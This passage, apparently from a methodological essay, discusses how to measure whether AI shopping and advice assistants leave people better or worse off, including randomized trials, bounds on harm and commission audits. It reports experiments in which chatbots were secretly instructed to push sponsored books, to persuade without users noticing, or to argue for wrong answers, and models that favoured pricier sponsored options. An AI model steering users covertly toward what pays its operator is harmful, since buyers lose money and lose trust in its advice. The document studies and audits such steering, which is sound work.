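The trial's estimates of loss depend on which group's weights are treated as correct. Bundorf and colleagues simulated the choices of all 29,451 people using the weights from each of the three groups. The three simulated choices and the plan with the highest score all agreed for only 13% of people. The researchers then treated the weights of people who had seen the scores as correct. By that standard, choosing with the weights of people who had no tool loses $82 a year on average, and choosing with the weights of people who saw only the information loses $55. But the group that supplies the standard always has a loss of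 zero, so if the researchers had used the weights of people who saw only the information, the scores would have appeared to do harm.

They acknowledge this assumption and also report a standard that avoids it by counting only money. On average, people's simulated choices cost $129 to $239 more than the highest-scoring plan, depending on which group's weights were used. That calculation assumes that stars and brands are worth nothing.

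In the trial, an outside company set the weights with a proprietary formula that applied the same view of cost and quality to everyone. A shop could instead infer the weights from what similar customers bought, but Bundorf and colleagues point out that this would copy those customers' mistakes. Asking each person, as Häubl and Trifts did, accounts for individual differences, but many people can't say how many dollars a star is worth to them. If the assistant asks, its questions may also influence the answers.

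An evaluator can record people's priorities before and after the advice and calculate the loss under each set. If an assistant does well only under the later priorities, the evaluator should look at what changed people's minds. Learning that the star rating covers customer service is a good reason to give the rating a different weight, and a better reason than seeing a plan marked "recommended".

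The dominance test still applies when weights change. If F and P differ only in price, caring more or less about sound or comfort cannot make P the better buy.

### What today's assistants recommend

An assistant may not give the same answer twice, so judging a single recommendation can mislead. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 questions that people had asked chatbots about what to buy. In September 2026 they submitted each question three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written answer called an AI Overview.

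The researchers measured consistency by dividing the number of products that appeared in both of two answers by the number that appeared in either. The average score for repeated questions was 0.42 for AI Overviews, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.18 for ChatGPT. If two answers name five products each, a score of 0.18 means they have only one or two in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

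ChatGPT was the least consistent but sounded the most certain. When it recommended products, 79% of its answers expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Someone who asks once and gets a confident answer can't tell that it might have been different an hour later.

Inconsistent advice isn't necessarily bad. Half of the questions were eight words or shorter, so many products could have suited the person asking, and the researchers didn't judge the quality of the recommendations. But an evaluator who wants to estimate an assistant's average loss needs to ask each question several times.

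How the evaluator gets the answers also matters. Researchers often send questions through a company's developer interface (API), which is quicker than using the public website. When ChatGPT received the same question through both routes at almost the same moment, the two sets of sources it displayed had only 12% of their websites in common. For Gemini, the figure was 15%. Evaluators may therefore learn little from the API about the advice that shoppers get.

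*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) examined what people bought. Zac and Gal gave 265 participants €15 each to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon, and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary online search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People using any of the chatbots spent more than those using search, and those using the steering version spent over €1 more, which is a lot on a budget of €15.

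Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour items that sell well, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. They found no meaningful difference in the Amazon ratings of what people bought, and concluded that chatbots raised spending without improving value.

The experiment is good evidence that chatbots made people spend more, but weaker evidence that people made worse choices. If the clothes were equally good, buyers were worse off by whatever extra they spent, but Amazon ratings are a crude measure of quality. They average the opinions of other customers, who may have judged a T-shirt partly on how cheap it was, and they don't show whether it fitted this buyer or lasted through washing. Some people may also like owning a familiar brand.

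### Good advice and good decisions

Hallak and colleagues judged what models recommended, while the Medicare trial measured what people chose. These measures can give different results because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Even when Greubel and colleagues' chatbot promoted the better provider, about 13% of people chose the other one.

Suppose assistant A recommends the best option to 90% of people, but only half of them do as it suggests. Assistant B is right for 80% of people, and 90% do as it suggests. Anyone who ignores the advice has a 60% chance of finding the best option alone. If people are equally likely to follow good and bad advice, the share who end up with the best option is:

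assistant A: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

assistant B: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

People make better decisions with assistant B, even though assistant A gives better advice. They would do better with either assistant if they could recognise its mistakes and ignore only those.

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, found little sign that people can do this. Each participant played an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. A chatbot first asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. Afterwards, participants ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored every stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met.

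The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For four stocks with no ties, it is:

1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank) ÷ 10

Someone who swaps the top two stocks and gets the others right scores 1 − (1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.8.

| Chatbot's information about the investor | Average correlation with the expert |
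|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| Preferences from the first conversation | 0.31 |
| Preferences, where the chatbot got more than half right | 0.48 |
| Preferences, where it did not | −0.23 |

Personal advice helped when the chatbot had understood the investor. When it hadn't, investors ranked the stocks worse than they would have by chance, which suggests that they were following its mistakes. Some misunderstandings arose because investors confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock".

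Participants didn't seem to notice how much the quality of the advice varied. On a seven-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the personalised chatbot at 5.7 and with the other at 5.3, but the difference wasn't significant. They trusted both about equally.

In a second part of the study, 31 people tried two personalised chatbots, one instructed to be outgoing and the other to be careful and reserved. People's rankings were closer to the expert's with the careful chatbot (0.26, compared with 0.12), but they were significantly more willing to use the outgoing one again. The outgoing chatbot talked more about the attractions of each stock and left out serious drawbacks. With so few people, the gap in ranking quality could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that people preferred the outgoing chatbot although it didn't help them choose better.

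The study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Today's models would probably be better at finding out what an investor wants, but it is less clear that people would be better at spotting the remaining mistakes, because they ask for advice about things they find hard to judge.

Using invented investors also made the evaluation easier than it would be with real ones. The researchers knew exactly what each investor wanted because they had written the profiles, and the expert gave all three preferences equal weight. A real investor might care far more about dividends than about a company's industry, and the expert's ranking could be wrong for that person.

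## Satisfaction compared with what would have happened otherwise

To measure decision quality, an evaluator has to know what a person needs and how much each need matters. People can say how satisfied they are without spelling any of that out, but a satisfied customer might have been even more satisfied without the advice. Counterfactual satisfaction allows for this. For person i:

counterfactual satisfaction = S_i(with advice) − S_i(baseline)

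S_i is how satisfied the person is, or would have been, with how things turned out. If the headphone shoppers' satisfaction exactly matched value minus price, the promoting assistant's results would be:

| | With the promoting assistant | With no assistant | Counterfactual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (40 people) | +$10 | +$40 | −$30 |
| Group 2 (30 people) | −$10 | $0 | −$10 |
| Group 3 (30 people) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
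| Average | +$1 | +$16 | −$15 |

People in group 1 are $10 ahead on P and might honestly give it a good review. But they would have bought F by themselves, so the assistant left each of them $30 worse off. Unlike regret, counterfactual satisfaction includes this loss even if they never hear about F.

### Withholding the assistant at random

No shopper can report how satisfied they would be both with and without the assistant, but a shop can estimate the average of each by using two random groups. Before anyone opens a chat, the shop randomly decides who will have the assistant. A few weeks later it asks everyone in both groups the same satisfaction question and subtracts one average from the other. The difference reflects the loss to group 1 even though nobody has compared F with P.

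The question has to make sense to people who bought nothing, so "How satisfied are you with the headphones you have now, or with having none?" is better than "How do you like your purchase?" Leaving out non-buyers can reverse the result. The 40 people who buy with no assistant are $40 ahead on average, while the 70 who buy with the plain assistant are $31.43 ahead. Surveying only buyers would therefore make it look as if the plain assistant cost people $8.57 each, when it made the 100 shoppers $6 better off on average. The buyers' average falls because the assistant brings in group 2, who gain $20 each instead of nothing. Fang and colleagues randomly withheld a chatbot, but they had ratings only from buyers who chose to leave them, so those ratings can't be used to estimate counterfactual satisfaction.

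These trials need a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb is:

people needed in each group = 16 × (typical spread of answers ÷ difference)²

If answers on a ten-point scale typically vary by 2 points and the assistant raises the average by 0.2, each group needs 1,600 replies. If only half of the people offered the assistant use it, the average difference shrinks to 0.1 and each group needs 6,400.

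Randomisation also doesn't guarantee that both groups use the scale the same way. If the assistant leads people to expect perfect headphones, they may give a good pair a lower rating than the other group would.

Results for one kind of product may not carry over to another. In a large online experiment by Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), showing people product ratings left them better off when everyone agreed on which product was best, but not when tastes differed. Algorithmic recommendations did help when tastes differed. A trial of an assistant that sells phone chargers would therefore be weak evidence about one that recommends novels.

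### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. Eight of the nine groups then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o, a popular model at the time. These eight groups differed in whether the researchers had told the model to emphasise safety, told it to suggest concrete actions, or given it the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about hobbies.

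About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as other advice. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised models, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

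Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other aspects of life into one well-being score. One point on a score like this is normally about the typical spread between people. Immediately after talking with the AI, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had discussed hobbies, relative to where they had started. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a margin of error from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so discussing a problem produced no detectable lasting gain over discussing hobbies.

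When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who said they had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. Their well-being also improved more. Both differences were about as large in the control group. Without that group, the advice would have looked successful. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

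The trial can't show whether the advice was better than no AI, because the control group also talked to one. Both conversations may have helped, or neither. Good advice about asking for a pay rise also might not improve someone's sleep or general mood within three weeks. A second model screened out potentially harmful messages, so the results may not apply to a chatbot without that filter.

### Inviting people to use it

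A shop may be unwilling to withhold its assistant from anyone, and it can't make people use it. But it can invite a random half of its customers to try it. Suppose that 10% of people use the assistant without an invitation and 30% use it with one. Average satisfaction, out of 100, is 60 among those who weren't invited and 61 among those who were. The estimated effect of using the assistant is:

difference in satisfaction ÷ difference in use = 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 points

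This is because the customers fall into three groups: 10% use the assistant with or without an invitation, 70% don't use it either way, and 20% use it only if invited. The invitation makes no difference to the first two groups, so the whole 1-point rise comes from the third. An average gain of 5 points for a fifth of the customers raises the overall average by 1 point.

The calculation depends on four assumptions, besides the invitation having a real effect on use:

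- The shop chooses at random whom to invite.
- The invitation affects satisfaction only by getting people to use the assistant.
- It doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used the assistant.
- One person's use of the assistant doesn't affect anyone else's satisfaction.

If the invitation comes with a voucher that raises everyone's satisfaction by half a point, only the other half-point comes from using the assistant, and the true effect is 2.5 points, not 5. An invitation without a voucher avoids this error, but fewer people may respond to it, which makes the estimate less precise. If the difference in satisfaction has a margin of error of 0.5 points either way, dividing by 0.20 gives the estimated effect a margin of 2.5 points. If the invitation had raised use by only 2 percentage points, that margin would be 25 points.

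The estimate applies only to the 20% of people whom the invitation persuaded. Keen users may gain more. People who ignored the invitation might gain less or more; the researchers in the Medicare trial predicted larger gains for those who declined to take part. The same division works when a trial offers a tool that some people ignore, and it gives the 10-point effect on switching plans for people who used the Medicare tool with scores.

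### How many people were helped?

Suppose an enormous trial has perfect randomisation and everyone replies. Without the assistant, 50% of people are satisfied, and with it 60% are. This result could occur if the assistant helped 10% of people and harmed nobody, or if it helped 50% and harmed 40%.

Here "helped" means satisfied only with the assistant, and "harmed" means satisfied only without it. Everyone else has the same result either way. The trial provides two equations:

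satisfied either way + harmed = 50%

satisfied either way + helped = 60%

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the share helped is 10 percentage points larger than the share harmed. The share harmed can't be negative, so the assistant helped at least 10%. Anyone it harmed is dissatisfied with the assistant, and only 40% of people are, so it harmed at most 40% and helped at most 50%. Both extremes fit the data:

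| | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied either way | 50% | 10% |
| Helped | 10% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 40% |
| Dissatisfied either way | 40% | 0% |
| Satisfied without the assistant | 50% | 50% |
| Satisfied with the assistant | 60% | 60% |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the general rule. If a share p₀ of people have a good outcome without the assistant and a share p₁ have one with it, then:

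max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Kallus proves that these two shares alone can't narrow the range any further. A larger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely, but the range between the limits would remain.

Knowing more about the participants can narrow the range for how many people the assistant harmed. Suppose that half of them are new customers, whose satisfaction rises from 20% to 60%, and half are regulars, whose satisfaction falls from 80% to 60%. The overall figures are still 50% and 60%. By the rule, the assistant harmed between 0% and 20% of new customers and between 20% and 40% of regulars. Overall, it harmed between 10% and 30% of people, so the trial now proves that it harmed someone.

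Kallus applied this method to an experiment with unemployed people in France who received job counselling from either a public service or private firms. Slightly more people found work within six months with public counselling. Based on those totals alone, switching everyone from private to public counselling might have harmed nobody. When Kallus accounted for people's characteristics, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, so the switch would have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found.

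The range can also shrink to a single figure. In the headphones example, suppose a good outcome means gaining at least $20. With no assistant, 40% of shoppers gain that much, and with the promoting assistant nobody does. Both limits are then 40%, so the trial would show exactly what share of shoppers the assistant harmed by that standard. If a good outcome meant gaining anything at all, group 1 would count as doing equally well with and without the assistant, and the results would not show their $30 losses.

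The rule also affects how to read a reassuring result in the trial of personal advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6–8% of people in every group got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. Suppose the figure was 7% both for people who discussed a problem and for the control group, who discussed hobbies. Compared with discussing hobbies, discussing a problem might have harmed nobody, or it might have harmed 7% of people while protecting a different 7%.

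When people make the same kind of choice often, an evaluator can randomly switch the assistant on and off for each person. For someone who orders dinner every Friday, it could be available on 20 of 40 Fridays. Comparing the two sets of meals would give some idea of whether the assistant helped that person, although they might remember a good recommendation and order it again when the assistant was off.

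### Recording the choice before the conversation

Researchers can also ask people to make the comparison themselves. After their ebook experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked people who had used a chatbot how it compared with traditional online shopping. Their answers can show whether the chat felt easier, but shoppers may not know what they would otherwise have bought. For example, people in group 1 might assume they would have found the same headphones, but more slowly.

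It is better for the assistant's owner to ask the person, before the advice, what they would buy right now, if anything, and how satisfied they expect to be with it. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) sets out a simple model of how recommendations affect choices. Without a recommendation, people choose whatever they expect to like best. A recommendation changes what they expect, and they choose again. In the model, if they make the same choice, the recommendation had no value to them. This leaves out time saved and peace of mind, but it helps identify the people whose purchase the advice may have changed.

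Researchers at the University of Minnesota run MovieLens, a free, noncommercial film recommendation site. From March 2023 to May 2024, they asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared 551 of these expected ratings with the ratings members gave at least a day later.

| Prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars |
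|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Best of the researchers' own models | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 |

The guesses were almost exactly right on average, which suggests that evaluators can learn from people's expectations. But that average covers only the 551 guesses, out of 26,020, that members followed up with a rating, and members had ignored 98.8% of the prompts. People may be worse at predicting how much they would have liked films they never watched.

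Members also slightly overestimated how much they would like the most promising films, giving an average of 4.5 stars to those they had expected to give five. The product someone intends to buy is usually the one they expect to like most, so comparing that expectation with their actual satisfaction after taking advice could make the advice look worse than it was.

### Does asking change the choice?

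Asking people about a product may also make them more likely to choose it. An earlier MovieLens experiment tested this, along with the effect of recommendations. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed 1,006 users for about six months in 2021. They randomised films instead of people. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes with similar predictions. They assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to a set the site could ask about, and one to a set it could both ask about and recommend.

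When users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films. It asked how they expected to rate each one and how sure they were. The site then recommended eight films. In the threes where the site had asked about or recommended at least one film, users watched:

- 1.2% of films in the control set
- 1.4% of films in the set the site could ask about
- 3.2% of films in the set it could also recommend

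By this measure, asking had a small effect. When the researchers counted every film users rated during the experiment, asking raised the figure by 1.1 percentage points and recommending raised it by another 1.3. Users may have seen some of those films long before the experiment. A shop that records intended choices could ask only a random half of its customers what they intend to choose, then check whether the two halves buy different things.

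Recommending a film also made users more likely to look up its details, by about 4 percentage points from a base of about 1.6% for films in the control set. On average, recommendations didn't make users more certain about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction, but they did both when users had been very unsure. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), a revised version, concludes that recommendations work more by informing people than by bringing films to their attention, especially for less experienced users.

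The experiment measured whether recommendations changed what people watched, but not whether people enjoyed their evenings more. Nobody knows what people would have done without the recommended film. Some may have watched it in place of a film from the control set. If recommendations moved viewing from 2% of each set to 3% of the recommended set and 1% of the control set, the gap would be 2 percentage points even though people watched no more films than before.

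A shop could measure what a change of mind was worth by running an experiment on customers who change theirs. Suppose 200 people intend to buy F, talk to the promoting assistant and choose P. With their agreement, the shop sends a random half F for $60 and the other half P for $90, then surveys everyone a month later. If these customers are like group 1, those with P will be $30 worse off on average. Some people might be annoyed at not getting the pair they chose, so the shop would have to tell them about the draw in advance and perhaps pay them to take part.

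### Comparing two products after use

People can compare their purchase with the alternative more reliably if they have used both. An evaluator could lend shoppers F and P for a week each, in random order, with the logos covered. The evaluator wouldn't tell them the prices or which pair the assistant had recommended. The shoppers would then say which they preferred and how much extra they would pay for it.

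The last question matters because an even split could mean that nobody can tell the two pairs apart, or that half the shoppers love F and half love P. In the headphones example, people would pay nothing extra for either pair, so anyone who bought P would lose the difference in price.

Covering the logos removes the influence of the assistant's praise, but it also removes anything people value about the brand. Evaluators also have to know what people would have bought without the assistant, or they may compare the recommendation with the wrong product. This method is practical for headphones or coffee, less practical for cars, and useless for pensions.

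### Putting a price on it

Satisfaction scores don't show how much money a difference is worth, and people can exaggerate when nothing depends on their answer. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a way to give people a reason to be truthful. An evaluator asks someone who bought headphones P to state the lowest price at which they would sell them. A computer then draws a price at random. If that price is at least as high as their answer, they sell at the computer's price. Otherwise they keep the headphones.

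Suppose P is worth $80 to the owner. If they ask for $100 and the computer draws $90, they keep something worth $80 when they could have had $90. If they ask for $60 and the computer draws $70, they have to sell P for $10 less than it is worth to them. Asking for $80 avoids both mistakes. Salvi and colleagues offered readers a simpler choice with a single price, which was to keep their ebook or take a dollar.

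Each person's gain in dollars is the value they state minus what they paid. If the shop has randomly withheld the assistant from some customers, and the evaluator counts non-buyers as gaining nothing, the difference between the groups' average gains estimates the assistant's benefit. If people state their values accurately, the headphones example would again give +$6 for the plain assistant and −$15 for the promoting one.

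One problem is that people often demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it. Suppose that owning headphones adds $20 to everyone's answer. The plain assistant would then appear to produce a benefit of $12, and the promoting assistant a loss of $9. Both results would be $6 too favourable because each assistant creates 30 extra owners among the 100 shoppers. The evaluator could instead ask people, before they own the headphones, to choose between them and various sums of money, but those people wouldn't have had a chance to use them.

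An evaluator can also ask people how much money they would accept to give up the assistant for a month. This puts a value on the whole service, including saved time, but people may be wrong about what life would be like without it. In 2018 Allcott and colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would accept to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the median amount was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group to stay off Facebook, and these people reported slightly higher well-being than those who kept using it.

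## Telling steering from helpful advice

A trial that randomly withholds an assistant can show that people ended up worse off with it, but not why. The assistant may have made mistakes, or it may have favoured the products that earned its owner more. A better product database would reduce the mistakes, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from recommending whatever earns its owner the most.

### Informing, persuading and steering

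An assistant can influence a choice in several ways:

- Informing means giving a person facts that bear on the choice and leaving the choice to them.
- Persuading means trying to bring a person round to a particular choice.
- Steering means moving choices towards an option because it pays the seller or sponsor, whatever its merit for the person.

Whether an assistant is informing or persuading depends on what it says, while whether it is steering depends on why it favours a product. In the headphones example, the plain assistant could argue hard for F, the $60 pair. That would be persuasion without steering, because it would argue for F whichever pair paid more. The promoting assistant could say only true things about P, the $90 pair, and still be steering, because it would praise F instead if F paid more. A reader therefore usually can't tell from a single conversation whether an assistant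 is steering.

Steering also differs from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers evidence that people can weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for instance by stirring up fear or inventing a deadline. The paper treats manipulation as a harm in itself, but counts its outcome as harmful only if it changes what someone believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. An assistant can steer without manipulating by giving sound reasons for whichever product earns its operator money.

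A changed mind isn't evidence of harm. Everyone in group 2 gains when the plain assistant changes their minds, while all 70 buyers lose when the promoting assistant changes theirs. Counting changed minds would show which assistant had more influence, but not which one helped. Even steering would be harmless if the owner earned more on F, because the promoting assistant would then recommend F and do shoppers as much good as the plain one.

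### The same persuader, right and wrong

A quiz makes it easy to separate good persuasion from bad because the researchers know the answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions each, with a reward for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by being convincing. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

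| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both directions, so it did more good when it was right and more harm when it was wrong. Whether people gain overall depends on how often the persuader backs the wrong answer. If Claude does so for a share w of the questions, accuracy is:

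82.4% − w × (82.4% − 55.1%)

When w is about 45%, this equals the 70.2% that people scored alone. Claude would therefore raise people's scores if it backed the wrong answer less than about 45% of the time, and lower them if it did so more often. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, the break-even point was about 32%.

The calculation assumes that people keep responding to the arguments in the same way, but they seem to learn. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers didn't fall significantly. Shoppers may not get the chance to learn, because nobody tells them afterwards whether a purchase was right or wrong.

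### The sponsored-book experiment

The largest test of steering in a shopping conversation is the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Their 2,012 American participants each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated titles, which cost between $2.99 and $10 on Kindle. Because the sponsored fifth was random, those books were on average as good as the rest. There were five versions of the shop:

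- Search: sponsored books appeared at the top of each page of results.
- Neutral chat: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and gave each its ordinary catalogue description.
- Persuasive chat: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
- Labelled chat: the chatbot pushed sponsored books just as hard, but readers got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label.
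- Hidden chat: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the differences between models weren't statistically significant.

| Measure | Search | Neutral chat | Persuasive chat | Labelled chat | Hidden chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% | 55.5% | 40.7% |
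| Overall experience, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Confidence that the book was a good fit, out of 5 | 3.85 | 3.84 | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.76 |
| Noticed any bias | 11.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 39.9% | 14.6% |
| Kept the book instead of taking $1 | 33.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |
| Change in that share after learning which books were sponsored, in points | −1.2 | −3.2 | −5.2 | −5.0 | −5.2 |

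People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using search did so only slightly more often, and switching to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. The share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but far more people still picked sponsored books than with the neutral chatbot.

The label and warning appeared to lower sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so they may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Salvi and colleagues also didn't randomly assign people between the labelled and unlabelled versions. They ran the labelled one a few weeks later with different recruits, so the timing or the mix of people could also explain the difference.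 Readers who saw the label had no strong reason to avoid a sponsored book, since it was as likely as any other to suit them.

The chatbots seldom lied to promote sponsored books. In persuasive chat, claims that contradicted the catalogue were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, while glowing language was 96 points more common. Descriptions of the other books were much more likely to contain caveats and warnings, or to be so flat that they gave no reason to read the book. Readers were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot described the other books in these ways. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign the tactics at random, so this is only an association, but it suggests that checking an assistant's claims about the product it recommends would miss much of the steering.

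### Which measures noticed

Conversion couldn't have revealed the steering, because everyone had to choose a book. Satisfaction ratings didn't reveal it either. People rated their experience equally highly with the neutral and persuasive chatbots, and rated both above search. Most of the satisfaction questions were about the shop, such as whether it was easy to use, so they were unlikely to reveal a worse choice of book. But people's confidence that their book was a good fit was also about the same across all five versions.

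Asking about bias worked a little better. In persuasive chat, 22.3% of people said they had noticed bias, about twice the share in neutral chat. About 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so most of these people weren't guessing. But in hidden chat only 14.6% said they had noticed bias, which isn't significantly more than the 11.7% in search. A company could take that result as proof that its assistant was fair, even though the assistant had shifted a large share of people's choices.

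The choice between the book and $1 didn't reveal the steering either. Telling people which books were sponsored reduced the share who kept their book more in the persuasive versions than in search, but it also reduced that share by 3.2 points in neutral chat. The 2-point gap between neutral and persuasive chat could easily be chance. Some people may have given up a book they liked because they resented being part of a trick.

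Only the share of people choosing sponsored books clearly revealed the steering. That measure works because the researchers assigned sponsorships at random. In an ordinary shop, a high share of sponsored sales might just mean that good products had sponsors.

### Does keeping the book mean no harm?

Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion gave people real conviction, since they kept their books about as often as anyone else. There is also some support for the stronger claim that the steering did no harm. The share keeping the book was 7.4 points higher with the persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one, with a margin of error from 1.8 points lower to 16.5 points higher. Even after learning about the sponsorship, 32.4% kept the book in persuasive chat, compared with 27.0% in neutral chat and 31.8% in search.

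But a choice between a book and $1 detects a loss only if the loss brings someone's valuation of the book below $1. Suppose steering moves 34 of every 100 readers to a book worth 50 cents less to them. The table shows two invented groups in which 35 of every 100 readers would have kept their book without steering.

| Group | Value to the 35 who would keep their book | Value to the other 65 | Share keeping the book after steering | Average loss |
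|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1.20 | $0.80 | 23% | $0.17 |
| Y | $1.80 | $0.60 | 35% | $0.17 |

In group X, steering lowers the book's value below $1 for 12 of the 35 people who would have kept it, and the test detects this. In group Y, the average loss is the same, but everyone who would have kept their book still does. The actual results rule out a 12-point fall, which is evidence against a loss like group X's, but they can't rule out one like group Y's. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2, which fits either group. Offering different people different amounts, or asking for a selling price, would help tell the groups apart.

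People decided whether to keep the book before they had read it, which is a more basic problem that finer prices wouldn't fix. If the chatbot makes a book worth 80 cents sound worth $1.30, more people will keep it, and the steering will look like a benefit. The researchers could have asked again a month later, when some people would have read their book and others would have given up on it.

Random sponsorship also made harm less likely than it might be in a real shop. The sponsored book was picked at random from a list of relevant, well-rated titles, so a reader lost only the difference between that book and the one they would otherwise have chosen. Real sponsors may pay most to promote products that people wouldn't choose on their merits. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) tested the advice of life insurance agents in India. The agents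 overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid high commissions and were worse for the customer in every respect than an available alternative.

Language models can behave similarly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, after only gentle encouragement in the operator's instructions.

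Sponsorship won't always favour poor products. A seller whose headphones people love may be able to pay more for each recommendation, because fewer buyers return them. As in the quiz, the harm depends on how often the persuader backs the wrong option, which an experiment with randomly assigned sponsors can't measure.

### Randomising the commission

The book experiment suggests an audit that could work for any assistant whose owner cooperates. For each shopper, the auditor randomly chooses which of several products will earn the commission, and otherwise lets the assistant work as usual. With the two pairs of headphones, the auditor then calculates:

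steering effect = share choosing P when P pays − share choosing P when F pays

If the assistant ignores commissions, the two shares will be the same except for chance. P's quality, its brand's fame, and any mistake the assistant makes about its battery life affect both shares equally, so subtracting one share from the other leaves the effect of the commission.

To turn this into a loss, the auditor needs to know what the moved choices cost people:

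average loss per person = share of choices moved × average value lost per moved choice

For the plain assistant, the steering effect is zero. With the promoting assistant, 70% of shoppers buy P when P pays and nobody does when F pays, so the effect is 70 percentage points. Each person who buys P could have bought the equally good F for $30 less, so the average loss per shopper when P pays is 0.70 × $30, or $21. That matches the earlier comparison with the same assistant without a sales incentive. There is no loss when F pays, so the harm in a real shop depends on which product usually pays more, and the auditor has to apply the result to the shop's actual commissions.

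People chose sponsored books 34.4 percentage points more often with the persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one. If each of those extra choices left the reader 50 cents worse off, the average loss was 0.344 × $0.50, or $0.17 per reader. If the sponsored books were just as good for the people who switched, the average loss was zero. The same amount of steering towards an insurance policy that was $500 worse would cost people $172 on average.

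The value lost should be averaged over the people whose choices the recommender changed. They may be mostly people who hardly care which product they get, so the average difference between the products would overstate the harm. Or they may be the people who know least about the products and have the most to lose. The auditor can avoid guessing by measuring how well off everyone is later and comparing the randomly assigned groups, though this takes many more people than detecting the steering. By the rule of thumb for trials given earlier, 1,600 shoppers in each group are enough to detect a 5-point shift in choices from about 50%.

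### Experiments with half of the answer

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) measured how much people's choices change when an assistant favours a different product. People discussed two products with an assistant based on GPT-4, which had secret instructions to favour one without lying. About 36% would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured that one instead.

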